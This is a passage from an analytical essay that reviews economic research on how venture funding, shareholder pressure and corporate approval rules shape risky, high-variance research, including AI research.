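Cheaper experiments in some fields can reduce other fields' share of venture funding. In their 2015 paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argued that because venture money is limited in the short run, it would flow out of fields with costly experiments and into those where experiments had become cheap. They offered this as a possible reason why biotechnology and clean energy struggled for capital while mobile apps did not. The later study supports only a weaker version of this argument. First financings in the comparison industries, where a first test costs a lot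 and reveals little, still grew from about 350 to 450 a year, and the researchers found no sign that funds specialising in these industries raised less money. But these industries' share of all first financings fell from roughly 48% to 39%, because investors had found a better use for additional money.

AI research could fall on either side of this divide. If a training method that works on a small model also works on large ones, a lab can test it cheaply and its investors can learn a lot from the result. If the method might stop working as models grow, investors have to pay for a large training run before they know much, which makes the project more like a new drug than a new website.

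### Supervision by investors

Investors who take little part in a company's first year may become much more involved later, once early success gives them a reason to stay. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf say venture investors routinely negotiate the right to dismiss managers or abandon the project. Even among successful venture-backed companies, many end up with a chief executive who is not a founder.

Founders Fund, a venture firm that invested in Facebook, has tried to attract founders by saying in its manifesto that it had never removed one as chief executive. According to the manifesto, venture firms remove roughly half of founders from that job within three years. That figure comes from a firm criticising its competitors, and some founders may step aside willingly. Still, the pitch suggests that founders worry about losing their jobs.

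Supervision might make companies better, or investors might just supervise the companies that were going to do well anyway. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, separated these two explanations by looking at new airline routes. A new route makes it easier for an investor to visit a company already in the portfolio, but it has nothing to do with why the investor chose that company. Nearly 90% of the 306 venture investors they surveyed said they would visit a company more often if a direct flight became available.

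Their data covered 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006. New routes cut the round trip between investor and company by an average of about two hours for 1,131 pairs. The companies then produced 3.1% more patents, with 5.8% more citations per patent, and their chance of listing on the stock market or being sold for a substantial sum rose by 1.4%. The researchers allowed for booms in either city, which might have attracted both airlines and inventors, and found similar effects when the new route came from an airline merger or a new hub.

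These gains are modest, but the researchers only measured what changed when the journey became easier for investors who were already supervising a company. The total effect of supervision could be much larger. The gains also came mainly from shorter journeys for the lead investor, who usually does most of the supervising when several firms invest together. The other investors in a round may be close to hands-off, but only because the lead investor is watching the company for them.

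Bernstein's data also cover an earlier period, ending in 2006, just as the cloud-industry investors began to supervise their first-round companies less. If closer supervision does help, Ewens and his colleagues point out that "spray and pray" withholds it from the young, inexperienced founders who probably need the most help. They see the spread of accelerators, which train groups of new founders over a fixed period, as a response to this gap. The first, Y Combinator, opened in 2005, and by the time of their study, estimates of the number of accelerators ranged from 300 to more than 2,000.

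Bengt Holmström sees close supervision as the main strength of venture capital. He argues that innovation requires unusual tolerance of failure, but that this tolerance can let people slack off unless someone watches the project carefully. That person also needs a reason to judge the project honestly. A manager in a large company may go easy on a friend's project, while a venture capitalist owns a large stake in the company and loses money if they judge it badly.

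The partners who make a venture firm's decisions have a much larger share of the profits than of the money at risk, so they have a strong reason to look for the next Google but a weaker one to save the last few million dollars of a failing project. They may have a better reason to stop funding it, which is that sitting on the board of a hopeless company leaves them less time for a promising one.

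None of this means that investors choose the research. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016) surveyed 885 venture capitalists for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* The respondents said a company's management team mattered more than its product or technology, both to their decision to invest and to the company's eventual success. Investors who believe this have good reason to leave technical decisions to the people they backed, but also to replace those people when things go badly. The respondents also rated choosing the right companies as more important than helping them afterwards, which fits a hands-off view of investors better than Bernstein's results do.

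Even when investors give no instructions, the need to raise more money can push researchers who choose their own projects toward work that outsiders can evaluate quickly. Founders who need another round in 18 months may choose work that will produce a visible result by then. An idea that no one could judge for four years would be a poor choice for them, even if every investor on the board had promised not to interfere.

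### Cutting losses and tolerating failure

Economists such as Gustavo Manso argue that people explore more when they won't lose their jobs for failing early. This seems to be an argument against investors who withdraw their money quickly. In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) accept that tolerating failure encourages founders, but argue that it also makes investors less willing to start funding certain projects.

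The earlier example shows why investors need to be free to stop. An investor who promised to continue after a bad first result would have to pay the full 100 every time, and the average gain of 47 would become a loss of 25. The founders could not solve this by offering a larger share of the company, because the investor would lose money even by owning all of it.

Tolerating a bad first result costs the investor much less when that result is less conclusive. Suppose a bad result still left a 5% chance of success. Continuing would then lose 15 on average instead of 90, and promising to continue would reduce the investor's average gain only from 47 to 35. Founders who feared an early closure could pay for the promise with a somewhat larger share of the company.

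In the model, tolerant investors end up with projects whose early results barely change their expected value, while investors who are quick to cut funding can back projects whose early results change it a lot. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call the latter projects more experimental, which they distinguish from being riskier. A project may have a tiny chance of an enormous payoff and reveal nothing until the end. Staged financing offers no protection in that case, so it suits only high-variance research that gives useful evidence along the way.

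The threat of closure can also deter founders from starting. In the example, they face an 80% chance of losing their jobs after the first experiment. Someone with a secure job elsewhere might reasonably refuse. Founders of the most exploratory projects have the most to fear, since a bad early result leaves their investors with no reason to continue. Some projects can therefore start only with an investor who tolerates early failure, others only with one who is ready to stop funding them, and some can't start with either.

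Investors also compete for founders, which can leave the most experimental projects without funding. If most founders strongly dislike early closure, every investor may find it more profitable to build a reputation for patience. A founder willing to risk a quick closure then can't find an investor on those terms. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that this could help explain why Europe and Japan have produced fewer radical start-ups than the United States, but their evidence is mostly anecdotal.

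They also apply the idea to Founders Fund. They argue that an investor who will never remove a founder should prefer people with a proven record to a student with no experience. The fund's stake in Facebook, which young and inexperienced founders started, fits this argument poorly. But one investment is weak evidence about a policy, and a fund can wait until a young founder has shown some success.

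Other researchers have found that tolerance of failure is associated with more innovation. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf do not dispute this, but point out that the finding covers only people who already have funding and leaves out the projects that a tolerant investor would have turned down. They cite two early studies as evidence that tolerance encourages innovation among those who receive money but makes investors less likely to fund untested people or ideas.

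Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think that bureaucracy often makes large companies too slow to end projects, whereas the common complaint is that these companies punish failure too harshly. Knowing this, a company avoids projects that it might need to end, so its research becomes more cautious even though its researchers are fairly safe from having their projects ended early. The two economists take the claim about slowness from earlier studies of corporate research and do not test it themselves. If they are right, a company that wanted more radical research would need to become less tolerant of early failure.

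Universities and government laboratories are also tolerant of failure, yet Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf count them among the main sources of radical innovation. These institutions do not need each project to be worth its cost to an investor, so they can keep paying for work that a profit-seeking backer would have stopped or never started.

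## How shareholder accountability discourages risky research

Unlike a university, a listed company has owners who want a profit, but they leave the choice of projects to managers. Premise 3 is that these managers avoid visible losses because shareholders will punish them. A manager has only one job and one reputation to lose, whereas a shareholder who owns a little of hundreds of companies barely notices one failed project. That shareholder should want every company to take any bet that is worth more than it costs on average, even if the manager would rather avoid it.

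### Why an owner may prefer the routine project

Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, used a simple model to explain why even an owner who does not mind risk may choose a routine project. The owner hires a manager to run a project whose result is

x = μ + e + ε

μ is the average result without effort from the manager, e is what the manager's effort adds, and ε is luck, which averages zero and has variance σ². The owner sees the result x but not e, so cannot tell hard work from good luck. Effort costs the manager ke²/2, where a higher k makes effort more costly. The manager's dislike of risk is r, and pay with variance V is worth rV/2 less to the manager than a fixed sum equal to its average.

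The owner pays a salary plus a share s of the result. A larger share makes the manager work harder, because the manager's best choice of effort is s/k. It also makes the manager's pay depend more on luck, and the owner has to offer a higher salary to make up for that. The best compromise is

s = 1/(1 + rkσ²)

and the project's net value, after subtracting the cost of the manager's effort and dislike of risk, is

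μ + 1/(2k(1 + rkσ²)).

The table compares two projects when r and k are both 1.

| | Routine project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Average result without effort (μ) | 1 | 1.2 |
| Variance (σ²) | 0.25 | 9 |
| Manager's share (s) | 80% | 10% |
| Net value | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Net value if the owner could see the effort | 1.50 | 1.70 |

The risky project has the higher average result, and an owner would choose it if they could watch the manager work. If they see only the result, they choose the routine project instead, because luck affects the risky project's result so much that giving the manager a large share of it would be a poor way to pay for effort. With a 10% share, the manager makes little effort.

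Effort can add at most 1/(2k) to the net value, or 0.5 in this example, so variance can never reduce the owner's net value by more than that. Any project with a μ above 1.4 beats the routine one, however uncertain it is. The model therefore explains why a company might turn down a risky project that is slightly better than a safe one, but not why it would turn down one with an average return many times higher.

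This calculation doesn't depend on the company's size, as Holmström points out, and a venture investor paying a founder faces the same problem. Large companies differ because their managers usually have routine work too, and mixing it with risky work weakens the incentive to do the routine work well. Suppose two managers divide two routine projects and two risky ones, with the same variances as before, and the owner sees only each manager's total. If each manager takes one project of each kind, luck causes most of the variation in both totals, and the best share is about 10% for both. If one manager takes both routine projects and the other takes both risky ones, the best shares become 67% and 5%, and the value that effort adds rises from 0.10 to 0.36.

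Holmström concludes that a company that wants more innovation should make its research groups more independent and more responsible for their own finances, and notes that companies sometimes spin off their research divisions. On this argument, large companies can reduce their disadvantage in innovation by reorganising.

### Managerial myopia

Holmström's other argument is that the stock market can cause managerial myopia, in which managers choose projects with earlier or safer results because outsiders judge them on what is visible. This can happen even if investors understand everything except which project the manager chose.

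Suppose a manager can choose a quick project that earns $10 million this year or a slow one that earns $13 million next year. Investors know about both options, but they see only the company's total profit, which also depends on the manager's ability. If investors expected the slow project, a manager who secretly chose the quick one would report an extra $10 million this year, which investors would take as a sign of talent. Next year's profit would disappoint them, but a manager who is less patient than the investors would accept that.

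Investors can work this out, so they expect every manager to choose the quick project. A manager who chose the slow one would fall $10 million short of expectations and look incompetent. Every manager therefore chooses the quick project, investors judge the managers' ability correctly, and shareholders lose $3 million at each company. No manager can change this outcome alone without convincing proof of which project they chose.

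Holmström argues that this behaviour should be more common in large companies because more of them are listed and because their managers can quietly move money among more activities to improve this year's profit. A start-up developing a single product has much less room to do so.

This argument is about delay, and its example involves no risk. Holmström applies it to innovation because new ideas usually take a long time to pay off. For an argument about risk, he uses the economist Douglas Diamond's work on lending. A young company with no record pays high interest, which can make a gamble more attractive than a safe project, because the lenders bear part of the loss if it fails. As the company builds a record of repaying its debts, its interest rate falls and its reputation becomes too valuable to risk. Companies therefore become more cautious as they become established, even if they have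 no outside shareholders.

### Rewarding late success

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asked how an owner should pay a manager to try something new instead of repeating what already works. His model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the manager can use an old method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or do very little. The new method is less likely to succeed the first time, but a success would show that it is better than the old one.

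For example, suppose the old method succeeds half the time, while the new one has a 36% chance of always succeeding and a 64% chance of always failing. A manager who uses the old method twice gets one success on average. A manager who tries the new method, and returns to the old one if it fails, averages 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 1.04 successes. Trying the new method is better overall, even though it is less likely to succeed on the first try.

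| Results in the two periods | Old method both times | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 25% | 36% |
| Success, then failure | 25% | 0% |
| Failure, then success | 25% | 32% |
| Failure, then failure | 25% | 32% |

In Manso's model, the owner cannot see which method the manager used but can learn something from the order of the results. A success followed by a failure can only mean that the manager stayed with the old method. The optimal contract pays nothing for an early success on its own and rewards managers who succeed twice or recover from an early failure. For the most radical projects, the owner may even pay for the early failure itself, because it is the best sign that the manager tried something new. A manager who fails twice can then earn more than one who succeeds and later fails.

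Holmström and Manso both recommend tolerating failure, but for different reasons. Holmström argues that luck makes results a poor measure of effort, while Manso's argument holds even for a manager who does not mind risk.

The threat of dismissal can reverse the manager's choice. If the company pays a bonus for every success and fires anyone who fails in the first period, trying the new method earns 0.72 bonuses on average and the old one earns 0.75, so the manager will stay with the old method. Manso points out that the threat also discourages idleness, so whether it helps or hurts depends on whether idleness or reluctance to try new methods is the worse problem.

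Owners also have to promise in advance to tolerate failure. An owner who sets pay one period at a time can reward success in the first period, which encourages the manager to use the old method, or failure, which encourages the manager to do nothing. Manso shows that the right long-term contract always costs less than a series of short ones, and that sometimes no series of short contracts will persuade the manager to explore.

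Listed companies can make such promises. Manso suggests share options that managers cannot use for several years, lowering the price of those options after a bad start, golden parachutes (large payments to departing executives), and protection from dismissal. Critics of company boards often want to restrict these practices because they can reward failure, but Manso thinks they could help for the same reason. Venture investors who cut off funding early offer no such protection, so Manso's model does not favour them over a patient company.

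### A laboratory test

Ederer and Manso tested these ideas at Harvard Business School in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager described a good recipe for the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it required a very different recipe, so participants who moved there would probably earn less at first.

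The groups, each of about 50 people, differed only in how Ederer and Manso paid them. One group received a fixed wage, another received half the profits from all 20 periods, and a third received half the profits from the last 10 periods only. Under the third scheme, failure in the first 10 periods did not reduce pay, while success in the last 10 increased it.

| Pay scheme | At the best location in the last period | Average profit per period (francs, the experiment's currency) |
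|---|---|---|
| Half of profits from the last 10 periods | 80% | 111 |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 102 |
| Half of profits from all 20 periods | 40% | 96 |

The people paid a share of only the later profits made the most money for the stand, although they received less pay on average than either of the other groups. Those on a fixed wage could also fail without losing pay, but they had less reason to experiment carefully. Only 55% of them kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid from later profits.

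Two more groups received the late-profit scheme, but the experiment would end early for anyone whose profits in the first 10 periods came to less than 800 francs. In one group, only 45% of the people who were not cut off finished at the best location. In the other, anyone cut off received 250 francs, and 65% of those who continued finished there. When Ederer and Manso included the people who had been cut off and compared everyone's choices after 10 periods, the threat of being cut off still reduced success, but the benefit of the payment was small enough to be due to chance.

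The threat resembles the one facing a chief executive who will lose the job after a bad year, and people who disliked risk reacted to it most strongly. But Ederer and Manso designed a task in which exploring paid off, and set the profit threshold low enough that people could reach it without exploring. The participants, who earned $24 on average, could also find the answer within an hour. The experiment is good evidence that judging people early makes them explore less, but it provides no evidence about how harshly shareholders judge.

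### Scientists with more time

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested the same idea on the careers of biologists by comparing two ways of funding research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, typically funds a specific project for three to five years and is unlikely to renew the grant if the project fails. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, chooses people instead of projects. It usually appoints them for five years, treats the first review leniently, and keeps paying for two years after it decides to end an appointment.

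The researchers compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with scientists from a pool of 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to those in the pool who most resembled the institute's choices. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that ranked lower in citations than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect both increases from scientists who were taking bigger risks.

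But the institute picks promising scientists, gives them generous budgets and makes them more prominent, all of which could produce more highly cited papers. These factors explain the extra flops less easily, although scientists who publish more will also have more flops.

A public body's rules do not always determine what its scientists do. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three proposed projects, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it, knowing he would lose his funding if it failed. The agency renewed his grant in 1984, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. The NIH funded this very risky project unintentionally, and only because Capecchi was willing to take the risk himself.

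Neither funder has shareholders, so the comparison supports only the general claim that early judgement discourages risk.

### What finance chiefs would give up

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed American finance executives at 401 companies for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. About 80% said they might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance if profit looked likely to miss its target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. Among technology companies, the figures were 90% and 72%.

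The researchers also described to executives a project with a return of 16% at a company that needed only 12%. Stock analysts were forecasting a profit of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's profit by 10 cents a share. If the company would still meet the forecast, the executives put the average chance of going ahead at 80%. If the project would cause a miss, the chance fell to 59%. If the company was already going to miss by 50 cents, it was 52%. Fear of missing the forecast can't fully explain the 52% figure, which surprised the researchers.

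Bonuses mattered less to these executives than their reputations. More than three-quarters agreed that concern for how outsiders saw them helped explain why they wanted to hit targets, and one told the researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." But a later study by the economist Stephen Terry, cited in Bunker's *The potential costs of "short-termism" to U.S. economic growth* (2016), found that chief executives' total pay drops by about 7% when their company misses market expectations.

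The survey has several weaknesses as evidence for premise 3. Only about one in ten executives replied, and they said only what they might do. The hypothetical project also had the same risk as the rest of the company, so the answers measure reluctance to accept a cost now for a gain later, rather than whether executives avoid projects that will probably fail.

The answers from 46 privately owned companies are a bigger problem. Of these, 86% said they would cut discretionary spending to meet a profit target, and their average chance of accepting the project that caused a miss was 63%, close to the figure for listed companies. Private companies also answer to lenders and owners, and the survey suggests they can create much the same pressure. However, the group is small, and a question about analysts' forecasts must have seemed strange to executives whose companies have no analysts following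 them.

### What happens when a company lists

A direct test of how public shareholders affect research compares similar companies with and without them. Comparing companies before and after they list can mislead, because they may list just after a breakthrough that they were unlikely to repeat anyway. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) instead compares companies that went ahead with a listing in the United States with companies that applied but withdrew and stayed private.

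Companies do not withdraw their applications to go public at random, so Bernstein used stock market movements as a roughly random influence on that decision. After a company applies, it spends weeks finding out what investors will pay. If share prices on the NASDAQ fall during the two months after the application, the company is more likely to withdraw. Such a fall is largely unrelated to how inventive any one company will be over the next five years, so Bernstein could compare companies that applied in the same year but faced different market conditions. As a check, he looked at price changes outside that period, when companies had already made their decision, and found no link with later inventions.

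*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* estimates that listing on the stock market reduced the number of citations a company's patents received by about 40%. An earlier version of the study (Bernstein, 2011) put the fall at 50%. The number of patents did not change, but the companies worked on more conventional projects. Some of their best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work.

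The newly listed companies also started buying more inventions. In the five years after listing, almost a third of their patents came from companies they had acquired, and these patents were better than the ones they produced themselves. Stanford GSB (2013) describes this as outsourcing innovation, and notes that Google had bought 100 companies since it listed in 2004. Shareholders were paying for new ideas, but often after someone else had borne the early risk. This fits the case for venture funding, since venture investors back many of the companies that listed companies buy.

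Bernstein considered other explanations. Private companies might have been doing too much research, or listing might have given companies the money to turn their inventions into products, leaving them less reason to look for new ones. He found support for the explanation that managers worry about their careers, but he did not rule out the others. His results come from technology companies that applied to list between 1985 and 2003, and may not apply to a company that has been listed for decades or one whose founder keeps control of the votes.

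*Going Public* (2015), in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, predicted that listing on the stock market would lead companies to introduce more innovations but fewer breakthroughs. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), a summary of the study, reports that it did. Counting new products alone would therefore make listing appear to help innovation.

### Doubts about short-termism

Critics argue that shareholders make American companies short-sighted. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, quotes one of them, Laurence Fink, who runs the investment manager BlackRock, as saying that more and more companies buy back shares or raise dividends while underinvesting in innovation. Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short‐Term Oriented?*, replies that critics have been saying this for at least 40 years. He argues that if they were right, the damage should have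 shown up in the companies' profits by now, but profits have not declined over time.

Kaplan's reply is a strong argument against the claim that short-termism is ruining American companies, but Premise 3 is a much weaker claim. A company that passes up a bet with a 5% chance of success usually suffers no visible loss, and if its competitors pass it up too, it loses no customers to them. Listed companies can also stay profitable by buying start-ups that took such risks, as many did in Bernstein's data. They can therefore earn healthy profits while doing too little high-variance research themselves.

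Estimates of the total damage also tend to be small. In Terry's model of the American economy, companies cut research to meet profit targets, which reduces economic growth by about 0.1%. Bunker doubts that the model will convince everyone but thinks there is strong evidence that companies make such cuts.

Investors do not always punish research spending that reduces current profit. Chan, Martin and Kensinger (1990), in *Corporate Research and Development Expenditures and Share Value*, examined 95 announcements of increased research budgets. Share prices rose on average, even when the company's profits were falling. The rise came from high-technology companies, while shares in low-technology ones fell. However, companies can choose what to announce, and managers who expected a bad reception may have kept quiet or left the budget alone.

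Acharya and Xu (2017), in *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, found that listed companies had more patents, and more novel ones, than private companies in industries that depend heavily on outside money. Listed companies had no significant advantage in industries that could pay for research from their own profits. Because companies choose whether to list, these comparisons are weaker evidence than Bernstein's of the effect of listing itself. But they suggest that access to money can outweigh the pressure from shareholders when research is expensive, as much AI research is.

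### Which losses shareholders punish

The strong form of premise 3, that companies answering to shareholders cannot fund high-variance research, has little support. Holmström's and Manso's models both allow for such research, and companies already use the kinds of contract Manso recommends. The weaker form, that answering to shareholders discourages this research, has the most support for companies' own research after they list, where Bernstein's method comes closest to isolating the effect of public ownership. There is also stronger evidence that managers dislike delay than that they dislike risk, since the survey and Terry's work on profit targets are both about timing.

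Shareholder pressure is more likely to discourage risky research when a company wants to increase spending on it sharply, or when the main business has a bad quarter and research is one of the easiest things to cut. The executives whom Graham and his colleagues interviewed feared surprises. Some said that investors were more forgiving when managers could explain why profit had fallen short, or when other signs of future growth were good. A company that spends the same amount on high-risk projects every year gives investors a predictable cost, which one more failed project does not change.

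## How large organisations choose projects

Even if a company's shareholders accept a steady amount of high-risk research, its managers still have to choose which projects to fund. Their selection process can disadvantage unusual ideas when there is no outside scrutiny. Government agencies have the same difficulty because they also work with fixed budgets and several layers of review.

### Budget rounds, hurdle rates and payback rules

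According to finance textbooks, a company should fund every project worth more than it costs, after allowing for risk and delay. Holmström observes that companies do not do this. Each year's proposals would cost far more than the budget, so companies commonly set a hurdle rate well above what it costs them to raise money. They also use payback rules, rejecting any project that will take more than a set number of years to earn back its cost.

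Suppose a research project costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of paying $400 million after eight years. Its average payoff is $20 million, a return of about 9% a year, so a company that can raise money at 8% should accept it. If the company sets a hurdle rate of 15%, the average payoff has to be about three times the cost, and a success would need to pay about $612 million. A rule requiring payback within five years would reject the project however large the payoff.

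Both rules penalise delay rather than risk. If the same project paid off after one year, its average return would be 100%, and it would easily clear the 15% hurdle despite failing 95% of the time. Risk causes trouble because the calculation depends on forecasts. Staff can forecast sales of an improved product from sales of the old one, but the case for the research project depends on an estimated 5% chance of success that nobody can check. A committee that put the chance at 2% would expect a payoff of only $8 million and reject the project under any rule.

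Staff also have a reason to spend time winning over their superiors, because proposals compete for the same money. Researchers know more about their own work than the people judging it, and can choose what to disclose. Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, argues that this gap in knowledge is especially wide for novel research, so senior managers who expect one-sided reports may avoid novel projects altogether. Raising the hurdle rate to counter exaggerated proposals also penalises accurate ones.

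### One approval or several

A large project usually needs approval from several people. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared two ways of combining the judgements of reviewers who make mistakes. A hierarchy funds a project only if every reviewer approves it, while a polyarchy funds it if at least one does. If each of n reviewers independently approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy funds it with probability pⁿ and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

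Suppose each reviewer approves a good but unusual project half the time and a bad project 30% of the time. If four reviewers must all approve a project, 6% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones get through. If the projects go to four independent funders instead, 94% of the good ones find a backer, but so do 76% of the bad ones.

For two reviewers, Sah and Stiglitz reduce the choice between the systems to what should happen when the reviewers disagree. If projects that split the reviewers are worth funding on average, one approval should be enough. This is the case when

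αx₁p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α)x₂p₂(1 − p₂)

where α is the share of proposals that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good project, x₂ is the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a reviewer approves each kind. If 5% of proposals are good, and reviewers are as fallible as in the example, one approval is better when a success earns more than about 16 times what a failure loses.

The table extends the example to 100 proposals that cost $1 million each. Five are good, and the other 95 would lose all the money spent on them.

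| Approvals needed out of four | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Net result if a success earns $10 million | Net result if a success earns $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 76% | −$25 million | +$115 million |
| Two | 69% | 35% | +$1 million | +$104 million |
| Three | 31% | 8% | +$8 million | +$55 million |
| Four | 6% | 1% | +$2 million | +$12 million |

Requiring three approvals works best with the smaller prize, and requiring only one works best with the larger prize. But if each failure cost the organisation $3 million, perhaps because it damaged the reputation of the managers involved, requiring a single approval would lose $29 million even with the larger prize, while requiring two or three would earn nearly $40 million. Managers who fear visible losses therefore have a reason to require more approvals.

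The calculation assumes that there is enough money for every approved project. The lenient rule, which requires one approval, funds 77 of the 100 proposals, while the strict rule, which requires four, funds about one. The strict rule does much better per dollar spent, because 29% of the projects it funds are good, compared with 6% under the lenient rule. An organisation with a small budget and thousands of proposals should therefore use the strict rule. The lenient rule makes sense when an organisation is short of exceptional proposals rather than money.

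Most venture funds get too many proposals and reject nearly all of them. But a founder rejected by one fund can go to another, as Google's founders did, whereas a researcher whose employer says no usually has to drop the idea or leave. Sah and Stiglitz loosely describe a market economy as a polyarchy made up of hierarchies. With the same fallible reviewers, three firms that each require two approvals would together fund 58% of good projects and 25% of bad ones, while a single reviewer would fund 50% and 30%. The three firms do better on both counts but need up to six reviews per project.

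A large company could copy this arrangement by giving several managers their own research budgets. Sah and Stiglitz doubt this would work unless senior managers firmly committed not to interfere, because people with the right to step in also have a duty to do so when something seems to be going wrong.

The arithmetic also overstates the advantage of having several funders, because their judgements are rarely independent. If four venture firms have the same doubts about an idea, asking all four is little better than asking one.

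### Letting one partner decide

Many venture firms set lenient rules for approving investments in the youngest companies. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American venture firms and received answers from 35, whose investment committees had about ten partners on average. At the seed stage, 60% of the firms let a single partner, called a champion, make an investment whatever the others think. Another 30% allow it unless a colleague vetoes the deal. The share that lets a champion decide alone falls to 20% for the next rounds and is lower still for mature start-ups. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so the same partners switch to majority or unanimous votes as companies grow.

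In the researchers' model, a start-up's value is the sum of several qualities, such as its team, product and market, and each partner can judge only some of them. If these qualities have very large outliers, the best start-ups are usually exceptional in one quality and mediocre in the rest, so most partners see a mediocre company and vote against it. If the qualities follow a bell curve, the best start-ups tend to be good at many things, and a majority will recognise them. The researchers also found that returns were much less uneven in later rounds than in early ones, which would explain why firms change their voting rule between the two.

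In one modelled example, a fund with five partners makes 25 investments. Its chance of owning at least one company that returns 10x or more is 56% if a single partner who champions an investment can approve it, 20% under majority voting and 15% if the partners must be unanimous. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from the firms' results.

Research on actual choices is less favourable to champions. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, used judges' scores for more than 7,000 applicants to a start-up accelerator run by an American venture firm, which admitted the companies with the highest average scores. They compared 48 companies that were admitted but would have been rejected if only each company's highest score had counted with 63 that were rejected but would have been admitted under that rule. The companies chosen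 by consensus were less likely to close and raised more rounds of funding afterwards. There was some evidence that the champions' choices included more very large successes. However, the firm had invested only in the consensus group, so its money and training may account for part of that group's better survival.

Fitzgerald and Ray also found that judges scoring applications alone gave marks 8% to 11% higher to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or education. The difference disappeared once the judges had interviewed founders together and discussed them. Some champions may therefore be enthusiastic for poor reasons, such as a shared background. A firm can reduce this problem by having partners discuss every deal before letting one of them decide.

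Draper Fisher Jurvetson, a venture firm, let a single vote approve an investment because it believed that requiring too much agreement had made it miss many successful companies. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) starts from this case and argues that changing the voting threshold may not have the intended effect. One possible reason is that people vote more cautiously when their own vote commits the money.

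Malenko and his co-authors say that large companies do not seem to use the champion rule much when choosing research projects, and suggest this is because the rule works only if the people voting want roughly the same thing. A venture partner who pushes through a bad deal shares the loss, but a corporate manager may gain staff and status from a favourite project even if it fails. If enough managers would use the rule to push through such projects, a company is better off requiring agreement, even though it will miss some of the best ideas.

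### Moving money to the best projects

A headquarters can also take money from one project and give it to another. In 1997 the economist Jeremy Stein argued that this can make a large company a better investor than outside shareholders who fund many single-project firms. The managers of a single-project firm will want to continue the project even when its prospects are poor, because they would lose their jobs if it closed. Managers at a headquarters that divides a limited budget among many projects have no such reason to keep any one of them going.

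Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, tested a version of this argument on cancer drugs. Companies test a new drug for safety in small Phase I trials, then for signs that it works in larger Phase II trials, and finally in even larger Phase III trials. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of succeeding in Phase II and would then be worth $200 million. A Phase II trial costs about $23.5 million on average, so going ahead has an expected loss of $3.5 million. But if keeping the project alive is worth $5 million to the managers of a one-drug firm, they will go ahead anyway.

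One study of 235 drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002 compared mature companies with small ones that had not yet developed a successful drug.

| | Mature companies | All small companies | Small companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase II | 12% | 6% | 4% |
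| Drugs that moved from Phase II to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The small companies continued developing drugs that larger ones would probably have dropped. This contradicts Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's claim that large companies are the ones too slow to end projects. Mature companies may also be better at running trials, and small ones may have been testing more unusual drugs, which would fail more often, but neither explanation easily accounts for the effect of cash. Small companies with little cash were only slightly more likely than mature ones to continue to Phase II, presumably because they had to persuade new investors first.

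Every company in the sample was publicly listed, so the comparison is between companies with one project and companies with many, not between venture funding and the stock market. It is still relevant to premise 2, because the cash-rich small companies resemble a neolab that has raised several years of funding in one round. A venture fund can shift money between companies much as the headquarters Stein describes does, but only when those companies seek more funding.

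Spiganti (2020), in *Can Starving Start-ups Beat Fat Labs?*, gives a theoretical reason to keep a research team short of money. In his model, an entrepreneur can secretly work on a safe project instead of a novel one, and only the entrepreneur sees the results. The investor does best by providing little money at first and increasing it quickly after early success. If the investor can see the results too, the investor does better by funding the team generously, as a large research department would.

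Large companies can also pay for research from their own profits. *Organization of Innovation and Capital Markets* (Orman, 2010) builds a model in which this makes them better than separate research firms when outside investors charge a lot to fund firms without collateral. When outside money is easy to raise, separate research firms are better because, as in Holmström's model, mixing research with routine work hides how each is doing. By this reasoning, large companies have less of an advantage when venture money is as plentiful as it was in the first half of 2026.

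### How mergers change research

Headquarters' power to move money between divisions may also discourage the research it is supposed to fund. If a division can lose its budget to another, its researchers have more reason to make their work look good and less reason to try something whose value is hard to prove.

Seru tested this by comparing companies acquired in friendly mergers with companies whose mergers had fallen through. To make the two groups comparable, he read news reports on the failed mergers and kept only those that had collapsed for reasons unrelated to research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. He measured the novelty of a company's research by how often later patents cited its patents. Novelty fell by about 60% after a merger, relative to the companies whose mergers had failed.

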